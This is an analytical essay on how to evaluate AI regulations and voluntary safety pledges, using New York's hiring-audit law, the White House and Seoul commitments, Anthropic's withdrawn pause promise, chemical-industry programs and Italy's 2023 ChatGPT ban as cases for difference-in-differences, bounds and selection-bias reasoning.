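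The researchers call this situation "null compliance", where the evidence is missing and an outsider can't tell whether that is a violation. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have commissioned an audit and decided to hide it, or might have posted one that the students missed. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits that the students had missed.

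A rise in the number of audits would also be ambiguous. A month after the law took effect, the researchers knew of 19 audits, including five from software vendors. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 up to early November 2024. More employers may have begun to comply, but the later team also had longer to search, and because the law requires a new audit every year, the total can grow even if no new employer posts one.

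The audits that employers do post are probably not typical. Their main statistic is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These employers had a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in court. Gerchick and colleagues add that many audits lack demographic data on some applicants, and that tools that appear to pass could often fail if those people were counted. An evaluator who tracked the published ratios could therefore see them improve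 only because employers were withholding more of the bad ones.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's enforcement records are no better as a measure. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same group and found at least 17 potential violations. One company may account for several of these, so they don't mean that half the companies broke the law, but the difference shows how much the count depends on who is checking. If the city adopts the stricter approach, recorded violations could jump without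 any employer behaving worse.

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, all 32 companies in the review had already published an audit, so the review did not examine employers that had posted nothing. The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but it declined recommendations to find out why there were so few complaints and to set up other ways of looking for violations.

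### Passing a law and obeying it

Enacting a law and complying with it can have different effects. The effect of enactment is the difference that passing the law made to all the employers it covers, including those that ignored it. The effect of compliance is the difference it makes to an employer to do what the law asks. If the law works only by getting employers to commission audits, the two are related simply:

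effect of enactment = additional share of employers that comply because of the law × average effect of compliance on those employers

Suppose each audit leads the employer to fix its tool, which raises the impact ratio for the worst-treated group by 0.10. If the law leads only 5 percent of covered employers to commission an audit, the average ratio across all covered employers rises by 0.005, which no study is likely to detect. If serious enforcement raised that share to 80 percent, the average would rise by 0.08, assuming audits improved the ratio as much at reluctant employers as at willing ones. The improvement might be smaller at reluctant employers, since they may ignore the results, or larger, if they have the worst tools.

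A study that found no change in New York would therefore be evidence about a law that the city hardly enforced. It would be useful to another city planning to copy both the law and its complaint line, but it would be weak evidence of what the same rule would do if inspectors checked compliance. Even with enforcement, the law might not have worked, because it requires employers to publish their ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer could comply fully and keep a biased tool.

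Local Law 144 also affected employers who never commissioned an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers had avoided AI hiring tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used the tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. A count of posted audits misses these employers, although the law may have changed their hiring more than anyone else's. Their response also means that an evaluator can no longer estimate what an audit does by dividing the effect of enactment by the rise in compliance. Even the direction of the effect on discrimination is uncertain, since the people who replace the software may be more or less biased than it was.

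### What is hardest to fake

An outcome is more trustworthy if someone outside the company has a record of it. For AI developers, release dates come closest to this standard, because thousands of customers know when they could first use a model. The main difficulty is defining a release. Google describes testing a model internally, then giving it to trusted outsiders, then to a small share of users, and finally to everyone. A company could appear to delay a launch by announcing it at a later stage, so an evaluator should pick one stage and use it for every company. Even when a launch is delayed, an evaluator can't learn from the release date what the company did with the extra time.

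When a company gives outside testers access to a model, both have records of it, so the arrangement would be hard to invent. In the 2025 index, five of 13 companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. But a company could easily make such testing useless, for example by giving testers two days with a weaker version of the model. Judging the access therefore requires knowing which version they tested, for how long, and whether they were free to publish what they found.

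Staffing is easier to manipulate because companies can relabel an existing team as safety staff without changing its work. Outsiders also have little information with which to check staffing claims, as only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organize the staff who develop and deploy their main models.

A company's description of its own security precautions is weak evidence of how secure it is. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, some of them only because the index asked. An independent audit is better, especially if the auditors try to break in. But companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and a security audit is hard to fake only if the auditor doesn't need the company's approval to get the next job. The potential violations that New York's Comptroller found included problems with auditors' independence, and *Null Compliance*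 cites studies of air pollution in which both firms and their outside auditors supplied false data.

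## Do companies that sign safety pledges behave differently because they signed?

The White House commitments are the best AI case for trying to tell whether signing a pledge changed companies' behavior, not just whether they complied with it, because researchers have scored every signatory on every promise.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording drawn from the text the companies had agreed to. One is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to people whose jobs require it. For each of the 16 signatories, the researchers searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

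The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 showed no evidence of doing so. They did best on watermarking and other ways of labeling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 percent. However, the researchers gave full marks to companies whose models produce neither, and Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way.

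These scores measure the compliance that outsiders can see. Wang and colleagues did not score the same companies before July 2023 or any company that never signed, so researchers cannot use their data for a before-and-after comparison or a difference-in-differences analysis.

### Who signed first

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten signatories 41. Wang and colleagues suspect that these gaps reflect which companies signed early or joined the forum, rather than any effect of doing so. The July and September signers all had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers think the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better.

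The data offer some support for this. All six forum members signed in July 2023, so comparing members with other companies is nearly the same as comparing early signers with later ones. The only other early signer, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early doesn't by itself lead to a high score. The September group also included companies such as Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which don't mainly build general-purpose models and had less to report.

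Part of the forum members' lead comes from the scoring. Membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. That could account for up to 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. An evaluator can't fix this by comparing forum members only with one another, because joining a forum was one of the promises. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after they signed, and if they joined because of the pledge, the comparison would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

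Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after a pledge, on what they did about each promise and whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise. A company has an interest in crediting its pledge, so its claim that the pledge changed its behavior would be weak evidence. A dated list of what it was already doing on the day it signed would be more useful.

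Companies that sign a pledge may not volunteer information about their progress. In 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections, which included a pledge of "transparency to the public." According to *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, 85 percent gave some information to a US senator who asked about their progress. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 responded to the Brennan Center.

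### How large could the effect be?

Even without a comparison group, an evaluator can calculate the largest and smallest effects that the data allow. These limits are called bounds.

There was some public evidence that 5 of the 16 signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), or 31 percent, protected their model weights. The effect of signing is 31 percent minus the share that would have had such evidence without signing. That second share is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 69 percentage points to an increase of 31.

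The effect can be negative only if signing led some companies to withhold evidence they would otherwise have published. This is possible, since a company's lawyers may prefer silence once its statements can be checked against a promise. If an evaluator assumes that signing never led a company to withhold evidence, the effect lies between 0, if all five would have published their evidence anyway, and 31 points, if none would have.

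| Promise | Signatories with public evidence | Possible effect, no assumptions (percentage points) | Possible effect if signing never made a company worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report models' capabilities | 16 of 16 | 0 to +100 | 0 to +100 |
| Protect model weights (any evidence) | 5 of 16 | −69 to +31 | 0 to +31 |
| Share information with government | 2 of 16 | −87.5 to +12.5 | 0 to +12.5 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | −100 to 0 | 0 |

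Without assumptions, the range of possible effects of signing is always 100 percentage points wide, and the data only determine where it lies. If we assume that signing never made a company less likely to keep a promise, the effect lies between zero and the compliance rate. It could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100 points if every company complied, but must be zero if none did. None of the 16 companies showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology, so under this assumption signing had no visible effect on that promise.

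Publication dates can narrow the range. If two of the five companies published their evidence on weight security before they could have known about the pledge, signing could have changed at most three of the 16, and the upper limit would fall from 31 points to 19. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence of the company's program against insider threats, but Anthropic first published that policy two months after signing, so it can't be used to count Anthropic as one of the two.

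The bounds also depend on the scores being correct. Wang and colleagues list Palantir in their text among the companies with no evidence on weight security, but give it full marks in their chart. If the chart is right, 6 of 16 companies had evidence, the average on this commitment is 23 percent instead of 17, and the effect lies between −62.5 and +37.5 points.

A more serious limit is that all of these figures measure disclosure rather than security. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company can have good reasons for not describing its defenses. Some of the 11 silent companies may guard their weights well, and some of the other five may not do everything they describe. The number of signatories that kept the security promise is unknown, so without assumptions the effect of signing on security could be anything from −100 to +100 points.

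### Ten frameworks and a deadline

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025, to publish a safety framework. At least ten had done so by the end of February.

| When the company first published a framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul announcement | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
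| June 2024 to January 2025 | Naver (June 2024) |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks existed before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused them. Google's is a harder case because Google published it only days before the announcement, when it presumably knew what it was about to sign. The framework may therefore be an anticipation effect, meaning a response to the coming pledge. The Seoul pledge could be responsible for at most eight of these ten frameworks.

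Six of the seven companies that published after Seoul did so in February, the last of the nine months starting in June. If each had been equally likely to publish in any of those months, the chance of at least six publishing in February would be about 1 in 84,000. This assumes the companies acted independently, but they watch one another closely, so the exact figure means little. Still, the deadline almost certainly affected when they published.

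It is less clear that the deadline affected whether they published. Some companies might never have written a framework without it. Others might have published one later in 2025, in which case the pledge brought publication forward by a few months. A company might also have had its text ready in the autumn and held it for the summit, in which case the pledge delayed publication. All of these would produce the same cluster in February. With thousands of companies, an evaluator could check whether the surplus in February matched a shortage in the surrounding months, but ten companies are far too few.

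The cluster is very weak evidence of how companies test and secure their models. A company could meet the deadline by writing down what its safety staff had done for two years, or by describing tests it had not yet run. The commitments also let each company choose what level of risk to treat as intolerable, so a company could publish a framework on time that required very little of it. To find an effect on practice, an evaluator would need to know when each company first ran the tests in its framework, when it installed the security controls, and whether it ever held back a model as a result.

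### The chemical industry's pledge

Pollution researchers have argued about selection into voluntary programs for decades, with much better data than exist for AI. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belong to a voluntary program. Evaluators can therefore measure members and non-members in the same way, both before and after the members joined.

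The chemical industry's main trade association created a program called Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt its codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider checked, and by 2000 the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

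King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

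Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up, yet a trade association could have credited its program with the industry-wide decline. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group because the program affected them too.

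Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that selection could have biased the result either way. A simple comparison makes the program look worse than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to reduce pollution and wanted help, and better than it was if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

The study used an instrumental variable, something that makes membership more likely and affects the outcome only through membership. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Meeting the Responsible Care codes then costs Dow less, so it is more likely to join, and membership covers all its plants, including one in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. Any resulting change in the Louisiana plant's pollution can be attributed to membership. The final version of the study, which covered 3,278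 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, though that error would make the program look better than it was.

The same two economists got far more favorable results for accidents, estimating that membership prevented about 3 a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members instead of using an instrument, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods suggest that the program helped, but the estimated benefit depends heavily on how they corrected for selection. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution codes because an explosion costs the owner money, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A pledge covering eight topics,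 like the White House commitments, could similarly work for some topics and fail for others.

Critics often blamed the program's failures on its lack of outside checks, so the program's decision to require them from 2005 allowed a test of that explanation. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared member and non-member plants before and after the change. They found no statistically significant effect on accidents, though this doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

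Companies had a reason to join even if they planned to change nothing. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its program. If membership protects a company's reputation this way, an evaluator can't treat joining as a sign of good intentions.

### Invitations from the government

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 program in 1991. The agency asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, and about 1,300 agreed. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. The agency announced that the country had reached the 50 percent goal a year early.

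However, the agency measured these cuts from 1988, three years before the program existed. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, concluded in 1994 that most of them could not readily be attributed to the program, because they came before it began or from companies that had not joined.

Later researchers tried to correct for this and still disagreed. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined. Some of these plants had also made their own commitments to the agency. Emissions fell over the period, but the plants' own commitments did not explain the fall. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, included plants whose parent companies had never joined and found that participating plants cut their releases significantly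 faster.

Both findings could be correct. Vidovic and Khanna estimated what a plant's own promise added once its parent company had made one. If a parent that joined pushed all its plants to pollute less, they would have missed that effect, because their comparison plants were under the same pressure. Bi and Khanna's result is more exposed to selection bias, since companies that joined may have differed from those that didn't in ways the data don't record.

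Another problem is that companies that don't sign may also change their behavior. In 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to set themselves a five-year target for reducing toxic emissions, and 44 accepted. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016) compared emissions from 2003 to 2012 and found that the invited plants reduced air pollution significantly whether or not they joined. The paper suggests that companies may have feared mandatory rules, which would have applied to everyone, if the voluntary program failed. Some of the decline could also be chance, because a plant that makes a list of the worst polluters has often had an unusually bad year.

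If invitations alone change behavior, comparing signers with companies that declined will understate the program's effect. This may also be true of AI pledges, since a developer that declined the White House's invitation would still have learned what officials were worried about and might have expected a law to follow. The effect of signing therefore differs from the effect of the pledge's existence, and a pledge could have a large effect on an industry even if signing made no difference to any one company.

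### Do treaties constrain or screen?

Political scientists have debated a similar question about countries. A government that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions, and took this as evidence that the legal commitment restrained them.

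Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accept the article are the ones already prepared to comply. On this view, the treaty screens countries by showing which ones would have kept payments open anyway. She modeled the decision to accept and the later behavior together, allowing for unmeasured influences on both, such as a government's political will. The treaty then appeared to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that had not, and still found that the commitment reduced restrictions.

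The two sides made different assumptions about what the data left out. Matching works if the recorded characteristics capture everything important about why countries accept. Von Stein's model instead needs correct assumptions about how the unrecorded influences behave, which are just as hard to check. For AI pledges, the missing factor would be what a company's leaders already intended to do, which matching companies by revenue or number of staff would not capture.

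A pledge that doesn't change how companies behave could still be useful if mainly careful companies sign it, because customers and governments could use it to identify them. But careful companies aren't always the ones that sign. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, were dirtier than the companies that stayed out.

### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy went further than most pledges. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research group in Oxford, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models"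 in that situation. Anthropic removed the commitment on February 24, 2026.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for regular risk reports and external review, and includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports a blunter reason from an executive, who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

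Anthropic's promise to pause may never have bound the company. Anthropic wrote the policy, judged for itself whether the conditions for a pause had been met, and could change the text at any time. It announced no pause in the two and a half years the commitment lasted. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider such commitments by AI companies worthless.

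The absence of a pause is weak evidence for this reading, though. If the policy worked as intended, Anthropic would have built its safeguards in time to avoid pausing, and outsiders would still have seen no pause.

The other reading is that a promise with no force would not have been worth removing. Anthropic could have left it in place and avoided the bad publicity. Its removal suggests that the company expected the promise to become costly, which fits the executive's remark about competitors. But this doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused, because a company in that position could also break its promise openly. It would choose whichever cost less, so:

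expected cost of keeping the promise = chance that the conditions for a pause arise × the smaller of (cost of pausing, cost of openly breaking the promise)

Suppose the conditions that require a pause have a one-half chance of arising, and the company would lose 100 by pausing, 20 by openly breaking the promise, and 5 by withdrawing it in advance. If the conditions arose, the company would break the promise rather than pause. Keeping the promise therefore carries an expected loss of 10, so the company withdraws it. The withdrawal shows that the company expected to lose something by keeping the promise, but not that the promise would have stopped it from training a model.

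The evidence therefore favors a limited version of the second reading. Anthropic seems to have expected that keeping the promise would become a burden, which would not be true of a purely symbolic pledge. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the promise had already changed the company's behavior. The promise may have led Anthropic to build safeguards sooner than it would have otherwise, and an evaluator could look for signs of that in the dates of its security upgrades and tests.

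The withdrawal also shows the limits of this kind of promise. A company that is free to withdraw will keep its promise only while keeping it harms the company less than withdrawing would. Pausing while racing competitors would do a company great harm, so a unilateral promise is least likely to hold in the situation it was written for. In Seoul, Anthropic and the other signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their chosen thresholds. That promise still stands, but it has the same weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models exceed them.

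## What can be learned by comparing places with and without an AI rule?

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, which makes the effects of pledges so hard to evaluate. Comparing places avoids this kind of selection, since a programmer in Milan, for example, did not choose whether Italy would block ChatGPT. Some confounding remains because governments have reasons for acting. A state where AI-made campaign ads are already spreading may be quicker to regulate them. Researchers have compared places in this way to study Italy's ban in the spring of 2023 and American state laws on AI content in elections.

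### Difference-in-differences as a regression

With two groups and two dates, difference-in-differences takes only a few subtractions. With thousands of people and many dates, researchers usually fit an equation to the data instead:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome at time t for unit i, which may be a person, a company or a state. The unit effect, α_i, accounts for everything about unit i that stays the same over time, such as a programmer's ability. The time effect, λ_t, accounts for whatever moves all units equally in a given period, such as the release of a model that everyone can use. D_it is 1 if the rule applies to unit i at time t, and 0 otherwise. β is the estimated effect of the rule, and ε_it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

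In the invented example of safety disclosures, regulated developers went from disclosing 40 items to 60, and unregulated developers from 25 to 35. The unit effects are 40 and 25, and the time effect is 0 before the law and 10 after it. D is 1 only for the regulated developers after the law, so 60 = 40 + 10 + β. This makes β 10, the same answer as before.

The unit and time effects don't account for something that changes over time in only one place. If Italian programmers took a longer Easter break than French ones, β would include the effect of the break. Researchers can control for such a difference only if they think of it and have the data.

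To see whether two groups were already diverging before the rule began, researchers replace βD_it with a separate coefficient for each period, measured relative to the last period before the rule. If the groups were moving in parallel, the coefficients for the earlier periods should all be close to zero.

Passing this check doesn't prove that trends were parallel. Suppose two countries are drifting apart by 1 percent a week, and each weekly coefficient has a margin of error of 8 points. Over the eight weeks before a rule, the gap changes by 7 percent without any coefficient differing significantly from zero. The check also covers only the time before the rule. Two countries can move together for years and then diverge the week a rule begins because one has a transport strike.

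### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT suits this method well. OpenAI cut off Italian users at the end of March 2023 with almost no warning, so they had little chance to prepare. It restored access on April 28. If losing ChatGPT affected their work, the change should have appeared suddenly and faded once access returned. Researchers looked for this change in the time-stamped records of public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

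The first estimate came out while the ban was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered. They measured output as the chance that a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download. Among users who listed an organization on their profile, the ban reduced this chance by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4 percent a day. The margin of error runs from a 9 percent fall to a 91 percent fall. They also tested three broader measures of activity, and repeated all four tests on users who listed no organization. None of these other seven estimates was statistically significant.

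A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day. It found no significant effect on this measure overall, or among experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017. Less experienced users became more active, by an estimated 10 percent or so over the first two business days and 8 or 9 percent on average over four days. Other programmers also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't easily spot. The main results no longer show releases separately, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the original 50 percent.

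A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, adding up the projects they started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed to others. This total fell by 6.4 percent in Italy during the ban, relative to similar users in the other two countries, and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2 percent, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

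| Study | Comparison countries | Period after the ban began | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | Austria, France | Two business days | Any release that day | −50%, users with an organization only |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Austria, France, Spain | Four business days | Any productive activity that day | None overall; +8 to 9% for newer users |
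| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Number of contributions | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for the newest users |

### Why the estimates disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that a four-day window is too short, since programmers design, write and test software over weeks. The window's length can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly figures show the largest drop, 7.9 percent, in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

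The choice of outcome could matter too, because a beginner might work on more days but write less code. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count contributions instead of checking whether there were any. The two studies also defined beginners differently, as roughly the newest half of users in one and the newest quarter in the other, and used different comparison countries. Nobody has shown which of these differences reversed the result.

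Easter is another possible source of error, because it fell on April 9 and the ban's first working week was the one before it. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday, which they describe as a public holiday in all four countries, although it is an ordinary working day in Italy. That mistake doesn't affect the comparison, since the day is excluded, but people may have stopped work earlier in the week, and the Thursday was a holiday in most of Spain. If programmers in the comparison countries left early for Easter, Italians would look more active whether or not they had ChatGPT.

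The economists tested this by running the same analysis on the week before Good Friday in 2022, when there was no ban. This placebo test produced almost no significant effects and no pattern like the one in 2023. Removing each comparison country in turn also made little difference. These are good checks, but the placebo test covers only one earlier Easter.

Bonabi and colleagues controlled for the number of working days in each country each week. The drop still shrank from 7.9 percent in the first week to 2.9 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the third, then rose to 7.4 percent in the fourth. A holiday could explain the rise. Tuesday, April 25 was a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not France, and a count of official working days misses people who also took the Monday off. Chance could also explain the pattern, since each weekly figure has a margin of error of six to eight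 points.

None of the coefficients for the weeks before the ban was statistically significant, which Bonabi and colleagues took as support for the assumption of parallel trends, but this support is weak. In the first two of those weeks, Italian productivity relative to the comparison group was 6.0 and 6.6 percent higher than in the week just before the ban, and those differences are about as large as the effect they were trying to measure. Averaging their weekly figures over all eight weeks before the ban gives the published fall of 6.4 percent, but using only the last four gives about 4 percent. Roughly a third of the estimate therefore depends on including the first four weeks, and Italy's relative productivity had already slipped by the last four.

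Some Italians kept access by getting around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied this in their first paper, using synthetic control. Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose sharply on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 percent higher over the week.

The studies therefore tend to understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. If half of Italian programmers had kept their access, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of 12.8 percent among those who lost it. Finding a way around the ban also takes time, which Kreitmeir and Raschky thought was the likely cause of the two-day drop in releases. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have a VPN. But the surge in searches on the first working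 day makes this a weak check.

Programmers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. If many did, the ban should have done less damage to projects in languages that Copilot supports. Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of 5.2 percent in those projects and 8.5 percent in the others, and saw no sign of substantial switching. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is well within the margin of error.

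The best evidence that the ban reduced output is that productivity recovered when access returned. However, reviewing other people's code and discussing problems did not change significantly during the ban, then rose to 9.6 percent above its pre-ban level afterwards. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for this work. But Italians had also had ChatGPT before the ban, so getting it back doesn't explain why they did more than before. Something else may have changed in Italy that spring, and it could have affected the productivity figures too. The published margins of error don't allow for this, because they treat each user as a separate piece of evidence even though only one country had a ban.

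Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of output unlikely. A fall of a few percent is plausible, and the effect on beginners could be positive or negative.

Other researchers looked at financial markets. According to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares widened. Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7 percent, according to a summary in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Losing one chatbot for four weeks could hardly have hurt their business that much, so if the estimate is right, investors were probably expecting longer or wider restrictions. The figure would then include the expected cost of rules that Italy never imposed.

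### What OpenAI changed

All of these studies measure side effects on people who used ChatGPT or invested in companies that did, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wanted to change how OpenAI handled personal data. On April 12, its *ChatGPT* (2023) listed the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, ask users to declare their age, and let people object to the use of their data for training. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data.

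OpenAI made many of the changes by the deadline. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that the company had published information about its training data, created an objection form for users in the European Union, and added an age check at sign-up. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, people could also ask OpenAI to erase information they considered inaccurate, but the Garante still wanted a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign.

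Comparing Italy with France would miss most of this, because OpenAI applied its response across Europe. Suppose an evaluator scores each country 1 if its users have the new objection form and 0 if they don't. Both countries go from 0 to 1, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. The ban may have caused the change in both countries, but this method can't detect an effect that spills over equally to the comparison country.

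On April 25, three days before Italy's ban ended, OpenAI let people turn off their chat history and so keep new conversations out of training, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Will Let Users Decide Whether AI Will Train on Their Data* (2023) reported. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* presented the switch as easier than the company's existing opt-out process. The timing suggests that pressure from Italy may have played a part, but OpenAI could have been planning the change already. Comparing countries can't settle the question, because every user in the world got the switch.

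The objection form and the age check are easier to attribute to Italy, because OpenAI introduced them within weeks of a regulator asking for them. The Garante's €15 million fine can't have been the cause, because it came in November 2024. But the threat of a fine may have mattered in 2023, since the Garante's investigation was still open. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

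### AI content in American campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that ban certain AI-generated election content or require a label on it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected data on 12,977 candidates who ran for office from 2023 to 2025. They checked text from campaign websites, emails and X posts with a commercial AI detector, and images with an OpenAI model. They then scored each campaign from 0 to 1 for how much of its content appeared to be AI-generated. Candidates for the House of Representatives in 2024 averaged 0.062.

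One of the study's regressions makes the laws look counterproductive. Candidates scored 0.003 higher in states that required labels than in states with no law, and 0.009 higher in states with a prohibition. The regression adjusted for state and year with random intercepts, which pull each state's constant toward the average, so the coefficient for a law can include part of a lasting difference between states. Only Texas and Minnesota had prohibitions, and both had them throughout the study. The 0.009 therefore shows that candidates in those two states differed from candidates elsewhere, but not what happened when a prohibition began.

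Gueorguieva and colleagues then used the regression with full state and year effects, in which only changes within a state count toward the effect of its law. The sign reversed:

| Candidates | Estimated difference under a law | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
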